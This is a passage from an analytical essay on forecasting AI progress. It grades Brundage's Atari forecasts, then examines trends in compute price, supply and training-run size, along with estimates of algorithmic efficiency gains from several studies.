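| Over 120% on Montezuma's Revenge, one of the hardest Atari games | 70% | No | 0.49 |
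| Over 120% in Labyrinth, a set of three-dimensional tasks | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| A really impressive result in transfer learning (reusing what a program learned on one task for another) | 70% | No | 0.49 |
| One or both of two named methods help to achieve that result | 60% | Counted as no | 0.36 |
| Speech recognition better than people on most benchmarks | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| No human beats the Go program AlphaGo in a match | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
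| A top-three program in a StarCraft tournament uses deep learning | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| A program matches the Atari score of A3C, a 2016 algorithm, with 5% of its data | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |

The squared errors add up to 2.68, and dividing by 12 gives 0.22, slightly better than always saying 50%. The three forecasts that extend a trend in scores average 0.12, and the other nine average 0.26. (Brundage meant to leave out the forecast about the two named methods, since it depended on the one above it, but his sum includes it. Without it the overall score is 0.21, and the eight remaining forecasts without a score trend average 0.25.)

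Brundage concluded that his extrapolations had done better than his other methods, and he wrote that he remained impressed by the power of simple extrapolations. His wrong forecasts all overestimated progress. He thought those for speech recognition and Montezuma's Revenge had failed partly because he trusted a few optimistic experts, and the one for transfer learning because the subject had been so fashionable.

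### A record bought with more compute

Both median forecasts came true because of one program, DeepMind's Ape-X, which reached a median of 434%. Ape-X runs several hundred copies of a game-playing program at once. Each copy plays its own game and sends its experiences to a central learner, which trains mostly on the most useful ones and regularly sends the copies an improved version of the program.

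According to Horgan and colleagues, Ape-X trained on 22.8 billion frames of each game, using 376 processor cores and one graphics chip (GPU). Rainbow, the best program with more ordinary resources, used 200 million frames and one GPU. At 60 frames a second, that is about 12 years of continuous play per game for Ape-X and 39 days for Rainbow. Ape-X trained in half the time Rainbow took because many copies played at the same time.

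Brundage asked Marc Bellemare, one of the creators of the Atari benchmark, to help him grade the forecasts. Bellemare agreed that Ape-X had the best results available, but objected that comparing it with earlier programs was mostly "measuring the availability of resources to AI researchers". He believed that with equal compute, all three score forecasts had failed. The closest median was Rainbow's 223%, well below 300%.

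If the same programs are judged against a different question and all three forecasts are marked false, their squared errors are 0.64, 0.36 and 0.36, and their Brier score rises from 0.12 to 0.45. The score for all 12 forecasts rises to 0.31, which is worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time.

Bellemare's objection seems right about how Ape-X got its score. Ape-X's learning method combined known techniques, including several from Rainbow. Horgan and colleagues also trained it on six games with between 8 and 256 copies playing, and found that scores consistently improved as they added copies. The central learner made no more updates, so more experience was enough to raise the scores.

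As evidence that the mean forecast had come true, Brundage cited *Noisy Networks for Exploration* (Fortunato, Azar and colleagues, 2017), whose June 2017 version reports means of 1,908% and 2,102%. The program with the higher mean had the lower median, 126% against 154%, so its mean must have come from enormous scores in a few games. A later version gives these two programs means of 633% and 524%, and 633% is the highest mean in its main comparison. The forecast still counts as correct only because Ape-X also had a high mean, which *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) gives as 1,696%. All three successes therefore depend on Ape-X, and if DeepMind had announced it a few months later, all three forecasts would probably have failed.

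### Stating what is held fixed

Unlike a price per watt, a record Atari score doesn't show how much developers spent to get it. It's more like the output of the world's largest solar farm, which can grow because panels improve or because somebody builds a bigger farm. Forecasting the record partly means forecasting how much compute the most ambitious laboratory will use, which Brundage's graph didn't show. In 2015 he had wanted people to state the resources, but his own score forecasts left them out.

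An unrestricted record can still be the right thing to forecast for someone who wants to know what the best-funded laboratory will be able to do next year, however many processors it uses. Katja Grace, who runs surveys of AI researchers, helped to ask them in 2016 when AI would be able to beat professional testers on all Atari games, defined as when this would be feasible within a year for one of the best-resourced laboratories. The median answers were a 10% chance by 2021 and a 50% chance by 2026. Grace (2020) reports in *Atari early* that DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human baseline on all 57 games in 2020, which she thought was probably enough to settle the question. If anything, these experts had been too cautious, whereas Brundage's incorrect forecasts were all overoptimistic.

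The best median score also rose among programs trained on similar amounts of data. With about 200 million frames, it rose from 223% in 2017, for Rainbow, to 731% in 2019, for a version of DeepMind's MuZero. With billions of frames, it rose from 434% to 2,041%. So an equal-data version of the 300% forecast came true, but up to two years late. The compute wasn't quite equal, though, because Schrittwieser and colleagues got more out of each frame by having the program repeatedly revisit old games and search for better moves, which takes extra calculation.

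Forecasters can also fix the score and measure how the resources needed to reach it fall, which is closer to a solar cost curve. Schmidt and Schmied came close to the original Rainbow's median score with a twentieth of the data in *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (2021). Training took 7.5 hours on one GPU, compared with 10 days for the original.

Brundage's last forecast in the table was of this kind, since it was about whether a program could match A3C's score with 5% of the data. He and Bellemare agreed that Rainbow had done so, but they had to work out how much data A3C had used. Bellemare first assumed 320 million frames, which would have made the forecast narrowly false. After comparing graphs from several papers, he revised this to about a billion. Five per cent of a billion is 50 million, and Hessel and colleagues report that Rainbow overtook every earlier program in their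 comparison within 44 million frames.

### How much twelve forecasts can show

A rough calculation shows that 12 forecasts are too few to establish whether Brundage was well calibrated or somewhat overconfident. If a probability p is exactly right, its expected squared error is p(1 − p), which averages 0.20 over the 12 probabilities he gave. If the outcomes were also independent, the standard deviation of the overall Brier score would be about 0.05. A perfectly calibrated forecaster could therefore easily have scored his 0.22, but the 0.25 from always saying 50% is also only about one standard deviation from the expected score.

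The contrast between 0.12 and 0.26 is weaker still. The two median forecasts overlap, so any result between 400% and 500% makes both true, and Ape-X's results also settled the mean forecast, so the three forecasts are closer to one success than to three. Brundage also knew Atari research better than most of the other subjects, which may have helped as much as the graph did. He made all of these forecasts over a single year and graded them himself, with outside advice on some.

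Brundage chose his ranges by eye, so nobody can rerun his method on other years or benchmarks to see how often it fails. Farmer and Lafond used one fixed rule, so they could test it on thousands of hindcasts.

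## Computing hardware: price, supply and spending

DeepMind's Ape-X set its Atari record largely because DeepMind could run hundreds of processors at once, so anyone who forecasts such records also has to forecast compute. But a forecast of compute can refer to at least three quantities. One is calculation per dollar. Another is total installed compute, the combined speed of all the AI chips in the world. The third is the amount of calculation a developer puts into a single training run. Each has a rough counterpart in solar power:

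| Quantity | Solar counterpart | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation per dollar, since 2023 | Watts per dollar | 1.49× | 20 months |
| Total installed compute, since 2022 | All the panels in the world | 3.3× | 7 months |
| Compute for one leading training run, since 2020 | The largest solar farm | 5× | 5 months |

The growth rate for the installed total comes from Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, and the other two rates come from Epoch AI's dashboard. Over five years, the three rates compound to increases of about 7-fold, 390-fold and 3,100-fold, so a forecaster who confuses them will be badly wrong.

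The combined computing power of newly sold chips rose about 6× in 2023 but has risen only about 2.5× a year since. If sales keep growing at 2.5×, growth in the installed total will settle at the same rate, because a running total of exponentially growing sales eventually grows as fast as the sales do. This already seems to be happening. *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (Li, 2026) puts recent growth in the total at 2.6×, well below the average since 2022.

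### Where the fivefold growth comes from

The compute in a training run equals the cost of the run multiplied by the calculation each dollar buys, so the growth factors of cost and price-performance also multiply. With cost growing 3.5× a year and price-performance 1.49×, compute would grow about 5.2× a year, close to the 5× that Epoch AI measures directly. Larger budgets contribute 0.54 orders of magnitude a year, roughly three quarters of the growth, and cheaper calculation contributes the other 0.17. The rates don't cover the same years, so the close match is partly luck.

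Longer runs are hidden inside the 3.5×, since keeping the same chips busy for twice as long costs about twice as much. To see them separately, one can write the compute as

number of chips × peak speed of each × fraction of peak achieved × duration

Epoch AI names more chips, better chips and longer training runs as sources of growth in training compute. In a data set of over 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025, it found that the performance of the leading ones grew 2.5× a year, while training compute grew 5× a year. The remaining 2× a year must have come from longer runs, from developers using a larger share of a machine or several machines for a single run, or from better use of the chips.

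Developers can't keep lengthening runs indefinitely. Suppose a developer wants to do as much training as possible by a fixed deadline, and has to keep whatever chips it starts with. Starting later means less time but faster machines. If available computing power grows as e^(gt), a run of length T completes an amount of calculation proportional to

T e^(−gT)

which is greatest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025. That makes g equal to ln 4, or 1.39, and the best length about nine months. Better algorithms would favour waiting even more. Once runs are that long, further growth has to come from budgets and chips.

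### Two projections of training compute

In *AI and Compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.5 months. The series ran from AlexNet, an image-recognition program, to DeepMind's Go programs in late 2017. Doubling every two years would have given about a sixfold increase over the same five years. Ryan Carey, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, argued that the trend couldn't last long because it depended on spending that grew far faster than the economy.

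AlphaGo Zero used about 10²³ FLOP in October 2017. Had training compute kept doubling every 3.5 months, the largest run would have reached about 10³¹ FLOP by July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the extrapolation is too high by a factor of about 20,000.

Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* (2022) avoids this kind of error by assuming that the fast trend will end. It starts from a doubling time of 6 months, which Epoch AI had measured for the years since 2010, and moves gradually to the 20 months that was typical before then. The growth rate at time t is a weighted geometric mean of the fast and slow rates:

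g(t) = g_fast^w × g_slow^(1−w), with w = exp(−(t − 2022)² / 2(R − 2022)²)

R is the "reversion date", when the trend is supposed to be about halfway back to the slow rate. (Epoch AI describes w as one half at that date, but the formula gives 0.61.) If R is 2030, the doubling time is about 7 months in 2026, 10 months in 2030 and 18 months in 2040.

Epoch AI chose R by updating Carey's analysis of how long budgets could support the trend and setting out three scenarios. If the cost of calculation takes 12 years to fall tenfold, the fast trend can last about 8 more years from 2022. If it takes 7 years and specialised chips help somewhat, the trend can last 12 years. If it takes 4 years and specialised chips help more, the trend can last 18 years. Epoch AI gave these scenarios best-guess weights of 75%, 20% and 5%. It then simulated 10,000 paths, each with a different reversion date and growth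 rates estimated from a random resampling of the data.

The median path reached 10^25.9 FLOP in 2025, with a range of 10^25.3 to 10^26.1. Grok 4 used about six times the median and more than three times the top of the range. Faster growth explains part of the gap, since three years at 5× instead of 4× a year adds a factor of two. The range was also too narrow because every path started from the same 2022 level, with no allowance for error in that level. The 2030 range is much wider, from 10^26.7 to 10^29.5, but Grok 4 reached the bottom of it five years early.

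Hardware has also improved faster than the most heavily weighted scenario assumed. At 1.49× a year, the cost of calculation falls tenfold in under six years, compared with 7 and 4 years in the two more optimistic scenarios. If that continues, the same method would put more weight on later end dates. Epoch AI described its results as projections of past trends, not its best guess about the future. Even so, a projection with an assumed end date, whose probabilities anyone can change, improves on one that extends the trend indefinitely.

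### What to count

All of these figures measure arithmetic, which is only part of what people want computers to do. Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggested a broader approach in *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, published in two parts in 2006 and 2008. They measured technologies by how well they store, transport or transform information in the first part, and energy in the second. A measure such as bits stored per dollar applies to punched cards, magnetic tape and disks, so it remains usable when one device replaces another. They found fairly continuous progress over about a century, faster in information technology than in energy technology.

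An AI chip processes, stores and transmits information, and any of these can limit its speed. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) models the speed and cost of inference using four constraints: arithmetic, memory bandwidth (how fast a chip can read its memory), network bandwidth between chips, and latency (delay). If we ignore latency and assume the other operations overlap perfectly, the time to produce a piece of text is the time taken by the slowest operation. For example, if the arithmetic takes 1 millisecond and reading memory takes 4, doubling the FLOP/s doesn't change the total, but doubling the memory bandwidth halves it.

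AI agents, which are models that work through long tasks in many steps, need a lot of memory. Models process text as tokens (words or parts of words) and keep intermediate results for earlier tokens in a cache so that they don't have to recompute them at each step. This saves arithmetic, but the chip has to store the cache and keep reading from it.

Li's *Inference Performance Index* (2026) rates chips on modelled agent work. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, explains the calculation. Each request has 262,000 tokens already in the cache and about 1,000 new ones to process. The index estimates how many of these requests a chip can serve at once. The estimate depends on the chip's arithmetic speed, memory size and bandwidth, links to other chips and ability to calculate at low precision. The index expresses each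 chip's capacity as a multiple of that of one GB300, a recent Nvidia chip.

By this measure, a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026). In 8-bit arithmetic it is only 2.5 times as fast. Memory explains part of the difference. Nvidia's H200 is essentially an H100 with larger, faster memory and no gain in FLOP/s. The GB300 has 8 times the H200's capacity, which implies that the H200 has about three times the H100's. Links between chips also matter, since GB300s connected in groups of 72 have about 1.9 times the capacity per chip of the closely related B300 in groups of eight.

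The index for all AI chips sold rose 4.6× (90% range 4.2× to 5.1×) between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while peak 8-bit arithmetic rose 2.6×. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300, provided about 73% of the agent capacity but only half of the arithmetic.

Tracking only FLOP/s would have missed almost half of that growth. But the index calculates what hardware could do on one workload, and when Epoch AI checked it against a real model, Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved about half of the predicted throughput. Software and storage can also change the result considerably. Nexithon Technologies describes a test by the companies WEKA and Nebius in which shared storage for cached context raised output per chip-hour 3.7× on the same processors. The workload can also vary, unlike a fixed unit such as the watt. Epoch AI's earlier exercise, *Is a compute crunch coming?*, used ag
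ent requests with 25,000 or 128,000 input tokens.

The 4.6× growth is also unlikely to continue. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 had 3.3 times the agent capacity of those sold a year earlier, so sales are growing more slowly than the installed total. The index rises eightfold from the H200 to the GB300, but only about 2.2× from the GB300 to its successor, the VR200. FLOP per dollar is still a reasonable measure for training, where arithmetic is more often the bottleneck. For agents, forecasters probably need both measures, though a single year of growth is a weak basis for extrapolating the newer one.

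### Power, chips and money

OpenAI's chips drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. Over the same period, its computing power rose about 17-fold, from 103,000 to 1.7 million H100 equivalents. Computing power per watt therefore grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so most of the expansion required more electricity.

Companies also need data centres to house the hardware, and a gigawatt-scale one takes about two years to build. The largest known site in November 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028, about 2.5 times as much. If training compute stayed on trend, it would grow 6.5× over those 14 months. Hyperion's added capacity won't be enough on its own to match that growth, but developers could make up the difference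 by using several sites, training for longer or building a larger site.

Chip supply sets a looser limit. At the end of 2025 there were 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips, about 40% of the world's AI computing power. If each equals 2.5 H100s, the world total was about 21 million H100 equivalents. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. If training achieves 40% of that, the world's AI chips could together complete about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months. Grok 4 used less than 1% of that. But if training runs keep growing 5× a year while the installed total grows 2.5×, the largest run's share doubles every year. By mid-2030 it would occupy nearly two fifths of the world's AI chips for three months, and by the end of 2031 it would need more chips than the world had.

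These figures are rough, and 8-bit training would delay the date by about a year. Epoch AI thinks the trends look set to continue through 2030. This calculation allows that, but only if someone can gather an unusually large share of the world's chips for one run. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that the leading developers use less than half of the total, and they need much of that share to serve customers.

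Money may run out sooner. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and that its spending is growing 4× a year. OpenAI's is growing 3× a year. Four more years at Anthropic's rate would take its spending from about $40 billion a year to $10 trillion, roughly a third of what the US economy produces. Spending growth has to slow well before then. If budgets for training runs stopped growing and the runs stayed the same length, training compute would grow only as computation got cheaper. It would then double every 20 months instead of every five, which matches the slow rate in Epoch AI's 2022 projection.

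### How closely hardware resembles solar

Calculation per dollar is probably the part of AI most like the price of solar panels, because it has a natural unit, at least for training, and a long record of improvement. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* describes an Epoch AI chart in which the price of compute falls by a factor of hundreds of billions in about 60 years from 1940, or a little over 1.5× more calculation per dollar each year. That is close to the current rate for AI chips, which get about 33% cheaper a year for the same amount of calculation. Solar modules had been getting about 10% cheaper a year, and lithium batteries became about 100 times cheaper between 1991 and 2024, or 13% cheaper a year.

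Training compute behaves more like solar production than solar prices, and forecasters have found production harder to predict. Growth in training compute slowed from about 11× a year in the period Amodei and Hernandez studied to about 5× a year since 2020.

Even the price trend for AI chips is less certain than the long record suggests. Epoch AI's series starts in 2023, and price-performance was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Blackwell. The estimated slope therefore depends on where the data start and end relative to chip generations. By Farmer and Lafond's simple formula, uncertainty about the slope accounts for 57% of the variance of a four-year forecast based on three yearly changes. The formula also assumes that yearly shocks are independent, which may not hold when improvement comes in bursts.

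One can also estimate a learning rate for AI chips. If calculation per dollar grows 1.49× a year while the installed total, a stand-in for cumulative production, grows 3.3×, Wright's exponent is ln 1.49 / ln 3.3, or 0.33. The learning rate is then 21%, much like solar's. Using the more recent 2.6× growth in the installed total would raise it to 25%. However, any two quantities that grow exponentially will produce a learning rate, and this estimate ignores decades of experience with other kinds of chip.

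Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts if limits on power, chip supply or money slow the building of data centres. Suppose growth in the installed total fell from 3.3× to 1.5× a year. Under Wright's law with an exponent of 0.33, calculation per dollar would then grow only about 1.14× a year. Training compute would grow more slowly both because budgets would be smaller and because each dollar would buy less calculation than it otherwise would have. Under Moore's law, calculation per dollar would keep growing at 1.49× a year.

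## Algorithms: how much less compute the same result needs

Better methods let a developer train an equally good model with less calculation, so a training budget can go further even if chips don't improve. To measure this, researchers fix a level of performance and compare the compute it takes at two dates:

efficiency gain = compute once needed / compute needed now

If a model took 10²⁴ FLOP to train in 2022 and another developer matched its performance with 10²³ FLOP in 2024, the compute needed fell tenfold, or about 3.2× a year. Researchers call this trend algorithmic progress, although most of their measurements also include the effect of better training data.

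Forecasters can combine progress in algorithms and hardware in one quantity, effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. A developer with 5 times the compute and methods 3 times as efficient has 15 times the effective compute. This multiplication assumes that better methods save the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs, which recent research disputes.

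### From chess programs to image recognition

Katja Grace's 2013 study, which Brundage cited, covered chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. For the two games, she estimated how much playing strength a doubling of hardware added and attributed the remaining improvement to software. Overall, she found that algorithms had contributed 50–100% as much as hardware. She suggested treating this result as optimistic, because people tend to notice and measure the problems on which progress is fast.

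Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, directly measured how much less compute later designs needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program. AlexNet's top five guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the test images. Hernandez and Brown trained each later design from scratch until it reached that accuracy. They calculated the compute by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images and the number of passes through them. EfficientNet, a 2019 design, needed 1/44 of AlexNet's compute, because it took 1/22 as many passes and half as many operations in each pass.

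A 44-fold saving in compute is log₂ 44, or 5.46, halvings. Over 84 months, that is one halving every 15.4 months, close to the 16 months Hernandez and Brown report. Over the same seven years, the original Moore's law, a doubling every two years, would have made hardware 11 times as efficient.

The 44-fold figure depends partly on an arbitrary choice of how long to train AlexNet. It had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if training had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. The rate also varies by task. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match an earlier result in machine translation fell 61-fold in three years. Their measure starts only when a program first reaches the chosen level of performance, so it leaves out any compute AlexNet saved compared with earlier programs, which they think could be a great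 deal.

Hernandez and Brown also estimated effective compute by multiplying their 25-fold efficiency gain up to 2018 by the 300,000-fold growth in training compute that Amodei and Hernandez had found. By this estimate, matching the systems of 2018 by scaling up 2012 methods would have taken 7.5 million times the compute used in 2012. Nobody ran that experiment, and Hernandez and Brown call this part of their work more speculative.

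### A scaling law that includes the date

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses published results for about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 rather than retraining them, which would be expensive. All the models were tested on standard collections of text and scored by their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token.

They started from a scaling law, an equation that relates the loss L to the number of adjustable numbers in the model, N, and the number of tokens it trains on, D:

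L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. The other two terms shrink as the model and the data grow. To add algorithmic progress, Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with effective quantities that grow with the year of publication, Y:

N_eff = N e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D e^(b(Y − Y₀))

In the equation, a model from 2020 is equivalent to a larger model trained on more data with the methods of the base year Y₀. Fitting the equation to published results gives estimates of a and b. Training takes about 6ND operations, so effective compute grows at the rate a + b when physical compute stays the same. The compute needed for a fixed loss therefore halves every ln 2 / (a + b) years.

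In the preferred version, the fitted coefficients imply that a is about 0.06 and b about 0.90. Their sum, 0.96, gives a halving time of 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. When Ho and colleagues refitted the equation to random resamplings of the data, the median halving time was 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the same result needs 2.7× less compute each year, with a range of 1.8× to 6.3×. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study for a rounded version of this range, 2–6×.

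These numbers are only weak evidence that nearly all the progress came from using data better. In the resampled fits, a tended to fall when b rose, so the data determine their sum much better than either one separately.

### What the regression has to assume

The equation makes efficiency depend only on the date, which implies every developer has equally good methods at any given time. Anson Ho himself calls this clearly false in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). If developers with better methods also tend to train larger models, the regression may not separate the effect of methods from the effect of compute. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and that true growth might be up to nine times slower than estimated.

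Compute and methods also improved together over the whole period. Because one rarely changed without the other, their effects are hard to separate. Solar forecasters have the same difficulty with time and cumulative production.

The equation also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Ho and colleagues tried versions in which the exponents α and β changed over time, which would allow savings to depend on scale. These fitted the data almost as well as the preferred version, so the data do not clearly show whether savings depend on scale.

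Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000×, but Ho and colleagues observed no gain as large as 10,000× in their data. As a check, they looked for later models that matched GPT-2, Gopher and Megatron-LM with less compute. The halving times for the compute needed were 5.9, 6.9 and 14.9 months. A later recalculation with updated data kept the central estimate but widened the 95% interval to between 1.5× and 64× a year.

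### Removing innovations one at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the inventions behind the 22,000×. They trained small Transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models, and replaced modern components with older equivalents. They measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and their savings overlapped. Multiplying the separate savings suggests that a modern Transformer needs 21.7 times less compute than an LSTM, the older type of network it replaced, but the measured saving was 7.9 times. Even with published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, the total stayed below 100×.

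Gundlach and colleagues then varied model size and found much of the missing gain. To reach an easy loss target, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. For a harder target, which takes more compute, it needed 29 times as much.

A little algebra shows why the gap can widen. Suppose the reducible part of the loss falls as aC^(−p) for the old design and bC^(−q) for the new one, where C is compute. Setting the two losses equal shows that the new design's saving is proportional to

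C^(1 − p/q)

where C is now the compute the old design needs. If p and q are equal, the exponent is zero and the saving is the same at every scale. If q is larger, the saving grows as developers spend more compute, even if nobody has invented anything new.

Gundlach and colleagues found this pattern for the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. They calculated a similar effect for a change in how developers divide compute between model size and data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. In 2022, DeepMind researchers concluded that data should grow in step with model size, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. The older advice wasted little compute in small runs and more in large ones. By contrast, reversing the main post-2017 changes to the Transformer made almost no difference to the exponent.

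At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a leading model in 2023, they estimate that the switch to Transformers cuts the compute needed by 352×, the change in balance by 3.7× and everything else by 2.6×. They put the total at 3,360×, or about 2.1× a year since 2012. The first two savings, which depend on scale, make up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total might be only 20×, or 1.3× a year, slower than hardware improved.

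The rate also depends on which old method serves as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large Transformers that use "mixture of experts", in which only part of the network processes each token. Compared with LSTMs, the efficiency of these models appears to rise 63% a year. Compared with ordinary Transformers, their advantage stays at a factor of two, so there is no growth. This may also explain why Ho and colleagues credited the Transformer with a gain of just 7.2×, since their equation allowed it only a fixed proportional improvement.

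The weakness of this research is how far it extrapolates. The LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, five orders of magnitude below the 2023 figure. Over that range, an error of 0.05 in the exponent of the saving would change the result by a factor of 1.8. Researchers spent years tuning Transformers, and similar effort might have made large LSTMs more competitive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an earlier total of 6,930× from the same research, twice the current total. The evidence that some savings grow with scale seems fairly good, but the size of the effect at the frontier is much less certain.

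### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues did not experiment with training data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues that better data explains most of the measured gain. Developers once trained on largely unfiltered web pages, but now they filter heavily, generate new material with other models and pay experts for examples.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined publicly known model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public data sets from the same years. They trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Replacing the 2019 data with the 2025 data cut the compute needed for the same result by a factor of 12.0, while updating the model design over the same period cut it by a factor of 3.7.

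The compute savings from the two kinds of gain must overlap considerably, as they did in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. If they didn't overlap, the separate gains of 12.0× and 3.7× would multiply to 44×, but the joint gain Patel and Han report, 1.57× a year, compounds to only 15× in six years. Patel and Han describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores.

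Patel and Han give several reasons why their rate is below 3× a year. Their models were small, and some inventions mainly make very large runs possible or stable. They also suspect that carefully filtering the training text matters less for large models, which can absorb more mediocre text. If so, the gain from better data would shrink with scale while the gain from the Transformer grew.

The falling cost of matching GPT-2 gives a rough check. Training the original cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Andrej Karpathy's nanochat can be trained for $73, about 600 times less, to match it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. The post attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, which leaves 100×. Even if all of that came from better algorithms and data, it would be only 1.9× a year over seven years. The post's guess is 5×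 from algorithms, 8× from data and 2.5× from using the hardware more efficiently, which puts algorithms and data together at 1.7× a year.

### Catching up with last year's best model

Measuring how quickly developers can match a past frontier model gives much higher estimates. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher started from a combined score on about ten benchmarks. For each score level, he selected the models that reached it with less training compute than any model before them, and fitted a line to their compute over time. A weighted average of the slopes gave 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or roughly 60×, so the compute needed halves every two months. The median slope was 16× a year. His overall estimate was 20× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 200×.

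Many of these lines rest on only a few models, and one implies a gain of 30,000× a year. In a more extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or about 240 million×, in a year. But xAI had probably used a lot of compute where OpenAI had used better methods, so the comparison reflects a difference between the two companies rather than a month of progress.

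*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used a similar direct comparison and got a central estimate of 10× a year, with individual results from 2× to 400×. Its main statistical method gave 6×. The paper had too few models of different sizes to test whether the gains depended on scale.

Closed models make these estimates less reliable, because companies often don't disclose how much compute they used. If the data omit the first efficient model to reach a score, the trend line starts too high and makes progress look too fast. For example, OpenAI's o1 has no good public compute figure and may have reached Grok 3's level earlier with less compute. Omitting an efficient model at the end of the period makes progress look too slow.

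Later developers also benefit from the models they are catching up with. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the stronger model's performance with about 3% of the compute, not counting the compute used to train the stronger model. Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed to reach an existing level of performance, but that doesn't mean the leading developer could get 30 times as much effective compute from the same compute budget. The compute needed to catch up may therefore fall much faster than effective compute at the frontier grows.

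The catch-up rate still matters for some decisions, such as setting rules that apply only above a compute threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026) examines this case, citing estimates from 3× to 60× a year. If a dangerous capability takes 10²⁵ FLOP today, developers could reach it with 10²³ in about four years at 3× a year, or in less than 14 months at 60×. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and the necessary hardware might eventually be too common to monitor. But methods that work well only at large scale would help small developers less than these rates imply.

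### Training, inference and longer reasoning

An algorithm that reduces the compute needed to train a model doesn't necessarily reduce the compute needed to run it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates from falling prices that algorithms make inference about 3× more efficient each year, after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition. That is close to Ho and colleagues' rate for training, but the similarity may be a coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that inference has become cheaper mainly because developers distil large models into small ones, which wouldn't reduce the compute needed to train the large models.

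Tadepalli needed a rate for inference and had few direct measurements, so he averaged four estimates. He gave half the weight to the inference figure, and a sixth each to Ho and colleagues' rate, a rate for image recognition and the part of Gundlach and colleagues' gain that does not depend on scale. The result is 2.5× a year, with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×. This is a reasonable compromise for his purpose, but it averages different quantities and depends on the weights he chose.

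Reasoning models complicate the comparison further because they use extra compute when answering. On some benchmarks, early reasoning models improved as much as if their developers had used about 10 times more compute for pretraining, the main stage of training. If researchers count only training compute, they leave out the extra compute used for answering, and the improvement looks like a pure efficiency gain. Most estimates also miss improvements in post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model for reasoning and other tasks, because there is little public data on how much compute this stage uses.

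### Choosing a rate for a simple model

The estimates are easier to reconcile when each one stands beside what it measures:

| Source | What is measured | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Training to AlexNet's accuracy, 2012–2019 | 1.7× |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining to a fixed loss, 2012–2023 | 2.7× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Modern Transformers against LSTMs at 10¹⁶ FLOP, 2012–2023 | 1.3× |
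| Gundlach and colleagues | The same comparison at the compute of leading models | 2.1× |
| Patel and Han | Data and model design together at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 2019–2025 | 1.6× |
| *The Price of Progress* | Inference with open models at a fixed benchmark score | 3× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training compute for a fixed combined score, main method | 6× |
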